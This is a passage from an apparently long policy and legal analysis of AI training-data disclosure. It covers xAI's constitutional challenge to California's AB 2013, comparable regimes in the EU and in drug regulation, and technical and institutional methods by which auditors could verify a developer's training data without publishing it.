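xAI has good evidence that it tries to keep its data secret. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, can open only the datasets they need, and lose access when a project ends. But a trade secret also needs value that comes from secrecy, which the name of a well-known source such as Common Crawl lacks. Bernal's demand for an example may seem unfair, since xAI cannot name a secret source in public without losing the secret. Courts can accept such evidence under seal, however, so xAI could have shown it to him in confidence.

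xAI also points out that courts in copyright cases have restricted access to AI companies' training data. Those orders show that judges take the secrecy seriously. But they also let the other side's lawyers examine the data in confidence, so they are better evidence against publishing datasets than against describing them.

The claim that AB 2013 forces xAI to publish its secrets is the weakest of the four. xAI says in a footnote that it has already posted a summary that "does not reveal its trade secrets", but fears California will find it inadequate. California had not said the summary was inadequate. OpenAI and Anthropic have also posted general summaries. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that if the attorney general accepts those summaries, xAI will have to explain why its own would have to reveal more.

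xAI's complaint about vagueness makes this premise weaker still. The company says that it cannot tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages, or whether it can answer some of the questions with a plain "yes" or "no". If short answers are enough, the law takes almost nothing. xAI's best reply is that AB 2013 asks for the "sources or owners" of datasets, and a court could later read that as a demand for names.

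Whether xAI could reasonably expect secrecy may depend on the model. xAI began developing its models in early 2023 and released Grok-1 that November. Lawmakers introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, xAI released Grok-2 in August, and the governor signed the bill in September. Grok-3 and Grok-4 followed in 2025. By the reasoning in *Monsanto*, xAI has its strongest claim over data it gathered for Grok-1, before anyone had proposed the law, and its weakest over data it gathered for Grok-3 and Grok-4, when it knew what the law would require. The models can't be separated completely, because a summary for Grok-4 could reveal a source that xAI found in 2023.

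California can answer that no one promised xAI secrecy, even in 2023. In *Monsanto*, the company's claim for its oldest studies failed because no one had promised to keep them secret. But Monsanto worked in an industry that governments had regulated for decades, and it had given its studies to an agency. AI developers in 2023 had little reason to expect a rule about training data, and xAI had not given its data to anyone.

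It is also uncertain whether a company accepts a law's terms by continuing to sell. In a 2015 case about raisin growers, the Supreme Court said that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property. It distinguished *Monsanto* by saying that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". A court would have to decide whether a chatbot is more like a dangerous pesticide or ordinary produce. For safety information about the most capable models, the pesticide comparison is much easier to defend.

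xAI is right that AB 2013 contains no procedure for compensation, but this may not be enough to block the law. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that courts should not normally stop a government from taking property if the owner can sue for payment afterwards. This is harder on xAI than on a landowner, because the value of a lost secret is difficult to prove and the company cannot get the secret back. It also makes *Reilly*, in which the court blocked the law outright, a less reliable guide.

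xAI argues as well that every forced disclosure of a trade secret is automatically a taking, because the owner loses the right to exclude others. It relies on a 2021 ruling that California could not make farms admit union organisers without paying. That case concerned physical entry onto land, and Musser considers such rules largely irrelevant to trade secrets. The company's argument that AB 2013 serves no public purpose because it mainly helps competitors is weaker still, since the Court in *Monsanto* treated help for competitors as a public purpose.

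xAI has therefore not shown a taking so far, but its argument could succeed against a more demanding law. If California required every developer to publish its full list of web addresses, xAI could easily show that the list had value and that the law forced it into the open.

### Testing xAI's speech argument

xAI wants the courts to apply the strict test. It argues that AB 2013 dictates what developers say, and that the law favours certain viewpoints because it exempts security, aircraft and military systems. Sokhansanj finds the point about exemptions weak, and it is hard to see what viewpoint an aircraft control system would express. xAI adds that lawmakers hoped the summaries would help people find biases, so the state is indirectly trying to influence what models say.

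Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit group that filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, wants the lenient test. It compares the summaries to ingredient lists and notes that xAI made the same comparison in court when arguing that its data was a trade secret. The group also rejects xAI's argument that the summaries cannot be commercial speech because the company has no economic reason to publish them, pointing out that tobacco companies have no economic reason to print health warnings either. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also argues that review should be relaxed, because users need accurate information about products that a few large companies control.

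xAI's best precedent is *X Corp.*, but most of AB 2013 is different. When a developer states how many data points it has or whether it bought them, it gives no opinion. Two of the items come closer to the line, because developers must explain how their data serves the system's purpose and why they cleaned it. "We removed duplicates" is a plain fact. "We removed propaganda" depends on what the developer regards as propaganda.

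Lawmakers who want to help bias auditors should therefore ask for measurements. Alder could report how much Swahili text its filter removed without taking a political position. If a law made Alder state whether its data was "fair", the company would have to adopt a contested definition of fairness, and a court might well apply the strict test.

California answers the property claim by stressing that the summaries can be general, but this makes it harder to pass the intermediate test, which requires the state to show that the summaries really help people. The sentence "We train on publicly available data" reveals no secret, but it also gives a customer almost no information, and xAI argues that consumers learn more from tests of the finished model. Under the lenient test, the state would need only a reasonable connection between the summaries and its aim, so this problem would matter less.

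Sokhansanj warns that if xAI persuaded the courts to apply the lenient test only to misleading advertisements, companies could then challenge ordinary disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental law.

### The drug-price case that could change both tests

The Supreme Court may revise the rules before xAI's case ends. Oregon requires drug companies to report pricing information to a state agency, which publishes it but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025), the Ninth Circuit reversed a lower court's ruling for the drug industry on both its speech and property claims. Judge Koh wrote the opinion, and Judge Bea dissented in part.

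PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's trade association, has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. It asks whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets, and whether a state can justify a reporting duty simply by saying that buyers know less than sellers about a product. xAI (2026) filed a brief in support of the drug companies.

In June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its opinion on the case. *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the Court does this in only about a dozen cases a term, which suggests that the justices are seriously considering the case. A ruling for the drug companies could help xAI on both claims. Even under the present rules, xAI can argue that AI was not a highly regulated industry when it began collecting data.

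### How EU law treats the same conflict

A developer cannot use the EU's trade secrets directive to resist a disclosure law, because such laws take precedence over it. The developer could still invoke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects property and the freedom to run a business. A court would then consider whether the disclosure law was proportionate, meaning that it went no further than its purpose required.

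The Court of Justice of the European Union showed how to handle a disputed trade secret in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile-phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too poor. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. Dun & Bradstreet refused to explain fully, saying its method was a trade secret.

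The Court held that EU data protection law entitled her to an understandable explanation of how the company had used her data. The company could, for example, tell her how different personal details would have changed the result. It did not necessarily have to reveal its algorithm, and a complicated formula would not have been enough. If the company believed an explanation would expose a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests and decide how much she could see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

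The ruling concerns automated decisions about individuals, so a novelist could not use it to inspect Alder's training data. But under the European procedure, someone independent reads the information before deciding whether it should stay secret. California's AB 2013 has no such procedure, so a developer that believes an answer would reveal a secret can only write something vague or sue.

### What a law should contain

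Lawmakers can avoid much of this trouble by stating exactly what a developer must publish. A form with defined units would address the complaint about vagueness and let a court see whether any item exposes a secret. The law should also apply mainly to models begun after it passes. It could require less disclosure for older models, since developers gathered the data for them under different rules.

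A developer also needs a way to object to a particular disclosure. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the safety of the most capable models, lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, and Sokhansanj regards this as a safety valve. But companies may remove too much if no one reviews their decisions. EPA's rules for chemicals suggest a better version, in which the company explains why information should stay secret and the agency decides whether it can.

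If an agency promises to keep a company's secrets permanently, publishing them later could be a taking, as it could for secrets EPA received between 1972 and 1978. Musser suggests that the law should not promise continued secrecy and should state whether and when the agency may publish. Scholars disagree about how far this protects the government, because some think the government cannot make a company give up property in return for a licence. Musser also recommends arbitration for companies that claim a loss, since courts approved such a system in *Monsanto* and struck down a law without one in *Reilly*.

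A law that followed this advice might say:

> A developer shall publish the share of its training text in each language and the share of each language that its filters removed. It may ask the agency, with reasons, to withhold a figure as a trade secret. The agency shall examine the figure in confidence and decide within 90 days. It may publish a withheld figure two years after the model's release. A developer that loses a trade secret through publication may seek payment in arbitration.

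After reading this, Alder could not claim that it had expected its figures to stay secret forever. The clause requires only facts, and Alder could add an explanation. Lawmakers should also put on record why people need each figure, with evidence such as the audit of C4, because *Reilly* shows that a court may not accept a merely possible benefit.

Musser mentions two further defences. Governments can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying, and states have traditionally had more freedom to protect public health. Neither is a safe basis for a routine duty to publish, because an annual summary is not an emergency measure and the Massachusetts tobacco law was itself meant to protect public health.

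Lawmakers can also regulate what a model does instead of making its developer publish anything. If a state required hiring software to meet a numerical fairness standard, the developer could keep its training data secret and would have no property claim against the state. But such a rule would not reveal poisoned documents or copied test questions in the data, so someone would still need to examine it.

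## Letting auditors inspect the data without publishing it

Courts, platform regulators and drug companies already let selected outsiders study secret data, usually in a room or on a computer that prevents them from copying it. Their experience shows how auditors could inspect Alder's 9 billion documents.

### Training-data inspections in copyright lawsuits

In a US lawsuit, each side normally has to show the other its relevant evidence before trial. Futurism reports that OpenAI let outsiders view its training data for the first time under an agreement with lawyers for Sarah Silverman and other writers. A magistrate judge adopted the agreed rules, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). The lawyers had to work in a secure room at a computer with no internet connection.

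The two sides in *Bartz v. Anthropic* proposed similar rules in February 2025. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Each inspector signs a confidentiality agreement, and the writers' side gives Anthropic the inspector's name at least three days before the first visit.
2. On the day, the inspector shows photo identification, signs a log on entering and leaving, and brings in no phone, camera or computer.
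3. Inside, an offline computer holds the data, a directory of the files and some standard programming tools. The inspector can request other software five days ahead.
4. The inspector can take notes, by hand or on a separate computer that Anthropic supplies. The notes can name particular files but cannot include any of the data.
5. To take out an extract, the inspector saves it in a special folder with its exact location. Anthropic has five business days to supply it or object, and a judge can settle the dispute.

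The log records who entered the room but not what they searched for. Anthropic may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying. This works for a lawsuit because a list of searches would reveal the lawyers' strategy. A public auditor's searches should be logged, and the log should go to the regulator, not to Alder. A second auditor could then repeat the work, and the regulator could check whether anyone had browsed users' chats out of curiosity.

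Judges sometimes go further and order a company to hand over an entire dataset. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that a court ordered OpenAI to do so in January 2025. The court kept the dataset's size and technical details out of the public record and told the parties to file a security plan under seal.

### What went wrong at OpenAI

The New York Times and the Daily News began inspecting OpenAI's training data in October 2024. In a joint letter to the court three weeks later, the Times and its fellow plaintiffs said their lawyers and experts had already spent 27 person-days on the work and had found millions of their articles, but did not know how many more there were. They also complained of nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week.

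OpenAI said in the same letter that it had organised several hundred terabytes of text for the inspectors and installed hundreds of software tools. It said the publishers' consultants had apparently caused the interruptions by overloading the system with badly written searches, and that other plaintiffs' inspections had gone smoothly.

Later that month, OpenAI's engineers erased search results from one of the machines. Futurism reports that the publishers' teams had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of November. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folders. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* attributes the loss to a settings change that the Times had requested. It also says the Times had wrongly stored its results on a temporary drive and needed only to rerun the searches. Whoever was at fault, the inspectors' results were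 on equipment that OpenAI controlled. An auditor should have storage that the developer cannot alter.

The two sides also disagree about whether the inspection was necessary. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. In The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026), the publishers allege that OpenAI had already searched for their content. They say they learned this only when an OpenAI employee testified for a second time in April 2026. They want the court to make OpenAI pay for their time in the inspection room, among other penalties. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on evidence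 for the whole case.

A regulator could avoid much of this expense by having the developer run the searches while the auditor chooses what to search for. The auditor could include passages that are certainly in the data, such as pages from a Common Crawl snapshot that Alder admits using in full. If the search missed them, the auditor would know that the search did not work.

Privacy measures can also ruin an inspection. The publishers obtained a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which they sought as evidence of the model's output. They say in their motion that OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in the sample, roughly a thousand per conversation, and that the judge called the result "unusable". An auditor who asked for Alder's user chats could face the same problem. Letting the auditor read lightly redacted chats in a secure room would protect users better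 than releasing heavily redacted ones, and the auditor could still understand the chats.

### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request unpublished data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must use the data to study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content, or how companies reduce them. Medienrat (2025), the media regulator of Belgium's German-speaking community, gives the example of what social media feeds recommend to children. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. They were not written for AI training data, but lawmakers could adapt them.

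According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, a researcher first has to consider whether public data would be enough. If not, she applies to a national regulator through an EU website, specifying the data she needs and how she will keep it safe. She must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work, disclose who funds it and promise to publish the results free of charge.

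The regulator then decides how the researcher will get the data. According to *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025), by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, it must consider personal data, trade secrets and the security of the service, and it can require a secure environment, either a physical room or a remote system. The platform can ask for a change if it does not have the data, or if access would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken its security. It must then propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, adds that platforms must supply documentation with the data, including a record of changes. That would spare researchers some of the guesswork that slowed the newspapers' consultants.

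This procedure has advantages over a lawsuit because the researcher does not have to accuse anyone of breaking the law, and neither she nor the company decides what she sees. But a novelist could not use it to look for her own book, and companies may still resist. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access even to public data.

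### Secure environments for clinical-trial data

Drug companies let outside researchers study individual patients' records through platforms such as Vivli, a non-profit service, and Yale University's YODA Project. A researcher submits a plan that states her research question and statistical methods. If the reviewers approve it, her university signs an agreement that forbids her to identify patients or use the records for anything else. She then usually works on a remote computer that holds the records and the statistical software. She can take out tables and graphs, but not the records.

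Johnson & Johnson has given the YODA Project the final say on requests for its trial data, so the company cannot reject a critic's request. AI developers could give a university the same say over access to their training data without waiting for a law.

Remote access makes some work very slow. The reanalysis of Study 329, the paroxetine trial, took so long partly because the team had to read the patients' forms on a single-screen remote desktop. A remote desktop suits calculations on tidy tables much better than reading. Alder's auditors would need to do both, so they should be able to run their own programs on the whole dataset and read the documents those programs find.

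### Answering membership queries

Most people who want to know whether a developer used their work could find out from a search service, without entering a secure room. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents an open tool that traces a language model's output back to trillions of tokens of training text. A user selects an answer from one of the Olmo models, and the tool highlights long or unusual phrases that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. A match does not prove that the model took the phrase from that document, since the model may have learned it from several.

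Such tools are fast because they use an index, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The computer looks up a phrase as a person might look up a word in a dictionary, by opening it in the middle, discarding the wrong half and repeating. Even with Alder's 10 trillion tokens, it would need only about 44 steps. The list would take up about 60 terabytes, and storing it would be a small expense for a company that trains large models.

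The Olmo developers can show the matching documents because they publish their training data. Alder would answer only "Yes" or "No", but someone who asked enough questions could still learn a good deal:

- A rival could submit one distinctive sentence from each of millions of websites and reconstruct the list of sites that Alder crawled.
- A thief could submit "the code for the side door is" followed by each four-digit number in turn, and learn the code within 10,000 queries.
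- An attacker could publish pages in different styles, wait for Alder's next crawl and check which ones had passed the filter.

Limits on the number of queries help most against the rival. At 100 queries a day, checking all 30 million of Alder's domains would take more than 800 years. With 10,000 fake accounts, the rival could do it in a month, so Alder would also have to verify who was asking. Requiring each query to contain at least, say, 50 words would block most attempts to guess a code, although a thief who already knew the surrounding text could still try. Alder could also require people to show that they wrote the text or that it is about them.

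Another defence is to give a few wrong answers at random, so that nobody can rely on any single one. If Alder reversed 10 per cent of its answers, a researcher who submitted thousands of news articles could still estimate how many Alder had used by correcting for the known error rate. But a novelist asking about one book couldn't trust the answer. At that error rate, if 5 per cent of the novels people asked about were in the data, only about a third of the "Yes" answers would be true. Alder should therefore give authors exact answers about their own books and add errors only to bulk searches. It would also have to give the same answer each time, or people could repeat the question and take the majority answer.

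All of this assumes that Alder searches the data it really used. A dishonest developer could remove the embarrassing books from the index and truthfully report that the search found nothing.

### A fingerprint fixed before training

A cryptographic commitment makes it much harder for a developer to change the data later without being detected. Before training, the developer runs a program that turns the whole dataset into one short number, called a fingerprint, and gives that number to a regulator or publishes it. The number reveals nothing useful about the data, but if the developer later alters even a comma, the program will produce a different number.

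Suppose Alder has only four files, A, B, C and D, with fingerprints 412, 087, 655 and 230. To combine two fingerprints, Alder multiplies the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adds the results and keeps the last three digits.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine A and B | 3 × 412 + 7 × 87 = 1,845 | 845 |
| Combine C and D | 3 × 655 + 7 × 230 = 3,575 | 575 |
| Combine the two results | 3 × 845 + 7 × 575 = 6,560 | 560 |

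Alder deposits the number 560 with the regulator and trains its model. A year later, an auditor picks file C at random. Alder shows her the file, the fingerprint of D (230) and the combined fingerprint of A and B (845). She computes C's fingerprint herself and gets 655. She combines it with D's fingerprint, then combines the result with that of A and B, and gets 560. She now knows that C is the file Alder committed to, without having seen any of the others.

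If Alder had replaced C with a cleaned-up version whose fingerprint was 118, she would have got 283 instead, and the regulator would have known something was wrong.

Three-digit fingerprints would be easy to forge. Real ones have up to 78 digits, and nobody has publicly produced two different files with the same fingerprint under SHA-256, the usual method. For 9 billion documents, Alder would have to supply about 34 neighbouring fingerprints, roughly a kilobyte, with each file. It should also add a secret random number to each file before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise someone who saw D's fingerprint could use it to test guesses about D's contents.

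The auditor can combine this with random sampling. Alder fixed the list before it knew which documents she would choose, so it cannot prepare a flattering sample. But the commitment does not show that Alder trained its model on those files and no others.

### Proving that the model came from those files

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes the straightforward way to check that a model was trained on the data the developer shows the auditor. The developer hands over a record of the training run, including the data in order, the training program and copies of the model saved along the way. The auditor then repeats the training and checks whether it produces the same model. For a large model, that would cost as much as the original training.

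Rerunning only parts of the training takes less computing but can miss undisclosed data. Suppose that Alder's saved copies divide the run into 1,000 stretches, and that Alder secretly used other data in ten of them. An auditor who reran 100 stretches at random would use about a tenth of the original computing and still miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time. To cut that chance to 5 per cent, she would have to rerun about 260. Even an honest run may not be reproduced exactly, because chips can differ slightly in how they round numbers, so she has to allow some error, which a cheat could exploit.

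The auditor must also check the model's starting point. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) warns that a developer could train the model on private data before training it on the approved data. It suggests testing whether the model's initial weights look random, as they should if it had not yet been trained.

It also points out that the people doing the check have to decrypt the model, which the developer may value even more than the data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way around this. The inspector receives only fingerprints, and both sides agree on a neutral computer centre. The centre runs the check on the real files and tells the inspector only whether the developer passed. This works as long as both sides trust the centre.

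A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for that trust. It proves a statement mathematically without revealing the information behind it. Alder could prove that its model came from running a particular program on the dataset with fingerprint 560, and the auditor would learn nothing else. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) formally defines a proof as valid only if it matches the commitment to the data, so a developer cannot have one dataset audited and train on another.

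The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a design called ZkAudit, which lets auditors request further calculations on the hidden data after the developer has proved how it trained the model. For example, an auditor could ask what share of Alder's text is in Swahili and receive the figure with a proof that it is correct.

The survey also says that proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving how it produced an answer. *zkDL* (2023) reports one of the faster systems, which proved one training step of a 10-million-parameter network in less than a second. Each step used 64 examples, or roughly 4 billion arithmetic operations. It takes about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train a trillion-parameter model on as much text as Beam. If proving time grew in proportion, at one second per 4 billion operations, the proof would take about a billion years on the same equipment. With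 100,000 times as much equipment, it would still take more than 10,000 years.

Secure hardware is far closer to practical use. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The statement gives the fingerprint of the program that ran, and the program can add the fingerprint of the data it used. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the chip. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract such keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. This is a serious weakness for auditing training data because developers often have physical access to the machines they train on.

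The table gives rough costs. The figure for a commitment assumes that Alder's text takes up about 40 terabytes.

| Method | Whom the auditor must trust | Cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Nobody, for the files she checks | About half a day on one processor core | Works for any size |
| Rerunning training | Whoever runs the check | The share of training she repeats | Roughly 1 billion parameters |
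| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody | Under a second per small training step | 10 million parameters |
| Secure hardware | The chip maker, and whoever guards the machines | Usually less than 10% extra time to answer questions; more for training across many chips | 70 billion parameters, for answering questions |

For now, Alder could reasonably make a commitment for every model and let an auditor rerun a small part of the training. Nobody can produce zero-knowledge proofs for large models, so a law requiring them would be impossible to comply with.

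### Why it is so hard to show that nothing was left out

An auditor can confirm that a document was in the data by finding it there, but to confirm that Alder used no other data, she has to account for the entire training run. The affordable methods check only part of the run.

Even a perfect proof of the training run would leave gaps. If a model trained on pirated books had written some of Alder's training text, the proof would be correct, but the books would not appear in the data. The proof also would not cover consent or wages. It would cover the documents that Alder's filter rejected only if Alder had committed to them as well.

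Records made during training would narrow the gaps. Alder's software could fingerprint each batch of data as the model used it and send the fingerprints to an outside body every day. To hide a batch, Alder would have to falsify the record at the time, before it knew what an auditor would ask. The auditor could also compare the record with the amount of computing Alder used. By the usual formula, a model with 200 billion parameters needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 10 trillion tokens. If the data centre's records showed twice that, Alder would have to explain the rest. Failed experiments might account for much of it, so a discrepancy would justify further questions but wouldn't prove cheating.

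Employees often know about things that the records omit. A worker who saw colleagues download a pirated library can report it even if an auditor might never think to look for it. Whistleblowers need a confidential way to contact the regulator and protection from dismissal. Their employment contracts should not be able to stop them from disclosing trade secrets to the regulator.

Penalties matter because audits rely heavily on what the developer says. A named executive should have to sign a statement that the committed dataset is complete, and the fine for a false statement should exceed what the company could gain by lying. The AI Office can already fine developers for supplying false information. The OpenAI dispute suggests that the duty should also cover claims about what a developer can search, since a false claim can waste months of an inspector's time.

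### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for money has a reason to find nothing wrong. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million to check its accounts and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and required lead auditors to leave each client after five years.

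AI auditing needs similar rules. Developers could pay a fee to the regulator, which would choose the auditor and set the auditor's pay. Alder could object to an auditor who works for a rival, but it should not be able to pick a friendly one the way food companies do when they assemble panels to judge their own ingredients.

Auditors can come to favor developers even if developers don't pay them, because few people know how to search 9 billion documents for subtle problems, and many of those people have worked for a leading developer or hope to. Banning auditors from taking such a job for a year or two after an audit would help, but it would also deter some of the best candidates, so the regulator would have to pay well. University researchers can more easily meet Article 40's requirement that they have no commercial interest, because universities already pay their salaries. However, a university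 may depend on a developer for grants or free computing, and the auditor should have to disclose that.

Auditors can also leak what they see. If the data stays in the developer's secure room, nobody outside holds a full copy for hackers to steal. The greater risk is what auditors remember or write down. An auditor checking for test questions does not need Alder's exact mixture, so the developer should show each auditor only what her task requires. Auditors should face penalties for using what they learn for anything else, just as doctors face penalties for misusing a secret chemical name they were given to treat a patient.

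### Whether the public can trust a confidential audit

When inspection is confidential, the public has to trust what people it did not choose say about data it cannot see. The case against OpenAI shows why this bothers critics. The publishers say an employee's testimony proved that OpenAI could search its data all along, which OpenAI denies. The public version of the publishers' motion redacts the most important parts of that testimony, so readers cannot tell who is right.

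Auditors can answer part of this objection by publishing their findings without the data. An auditor of Alder could write:

> We examined the dataset with fingerprint 560. The quality filter removed 97% of Swahili pages. We read 1,000 of the rejected pages, chosen at random, and judged 640 to be of good quality. In the dataset, we also found 12 of the 1,000 questions from a widely used mathematics test.

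A rival learns almost nothing from this about how to build a better model. A Swahili speaker can use it to demand a better filter, and a customer knows to give the test score less weight. A second auditor can use the fingerprint to confirm that she has the same data, so the public does not have to rely on one person's judgement. Researchers who use clinical-trial platforms already publish in this way, and Article 40 requires it.

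The reply fails if the developer can veto the auditor's report. Lawsuits are a poor model for this, because inspectors in them must treat even their own notes as highly confidential. A law could give Alder 30 days to point out trade secrets in a draft and let the regulator decide what to remove. The auditor should also be free to state which questions she was not allowed to investigate, since a clean report means little if Alder kept her from seeing the user chats.
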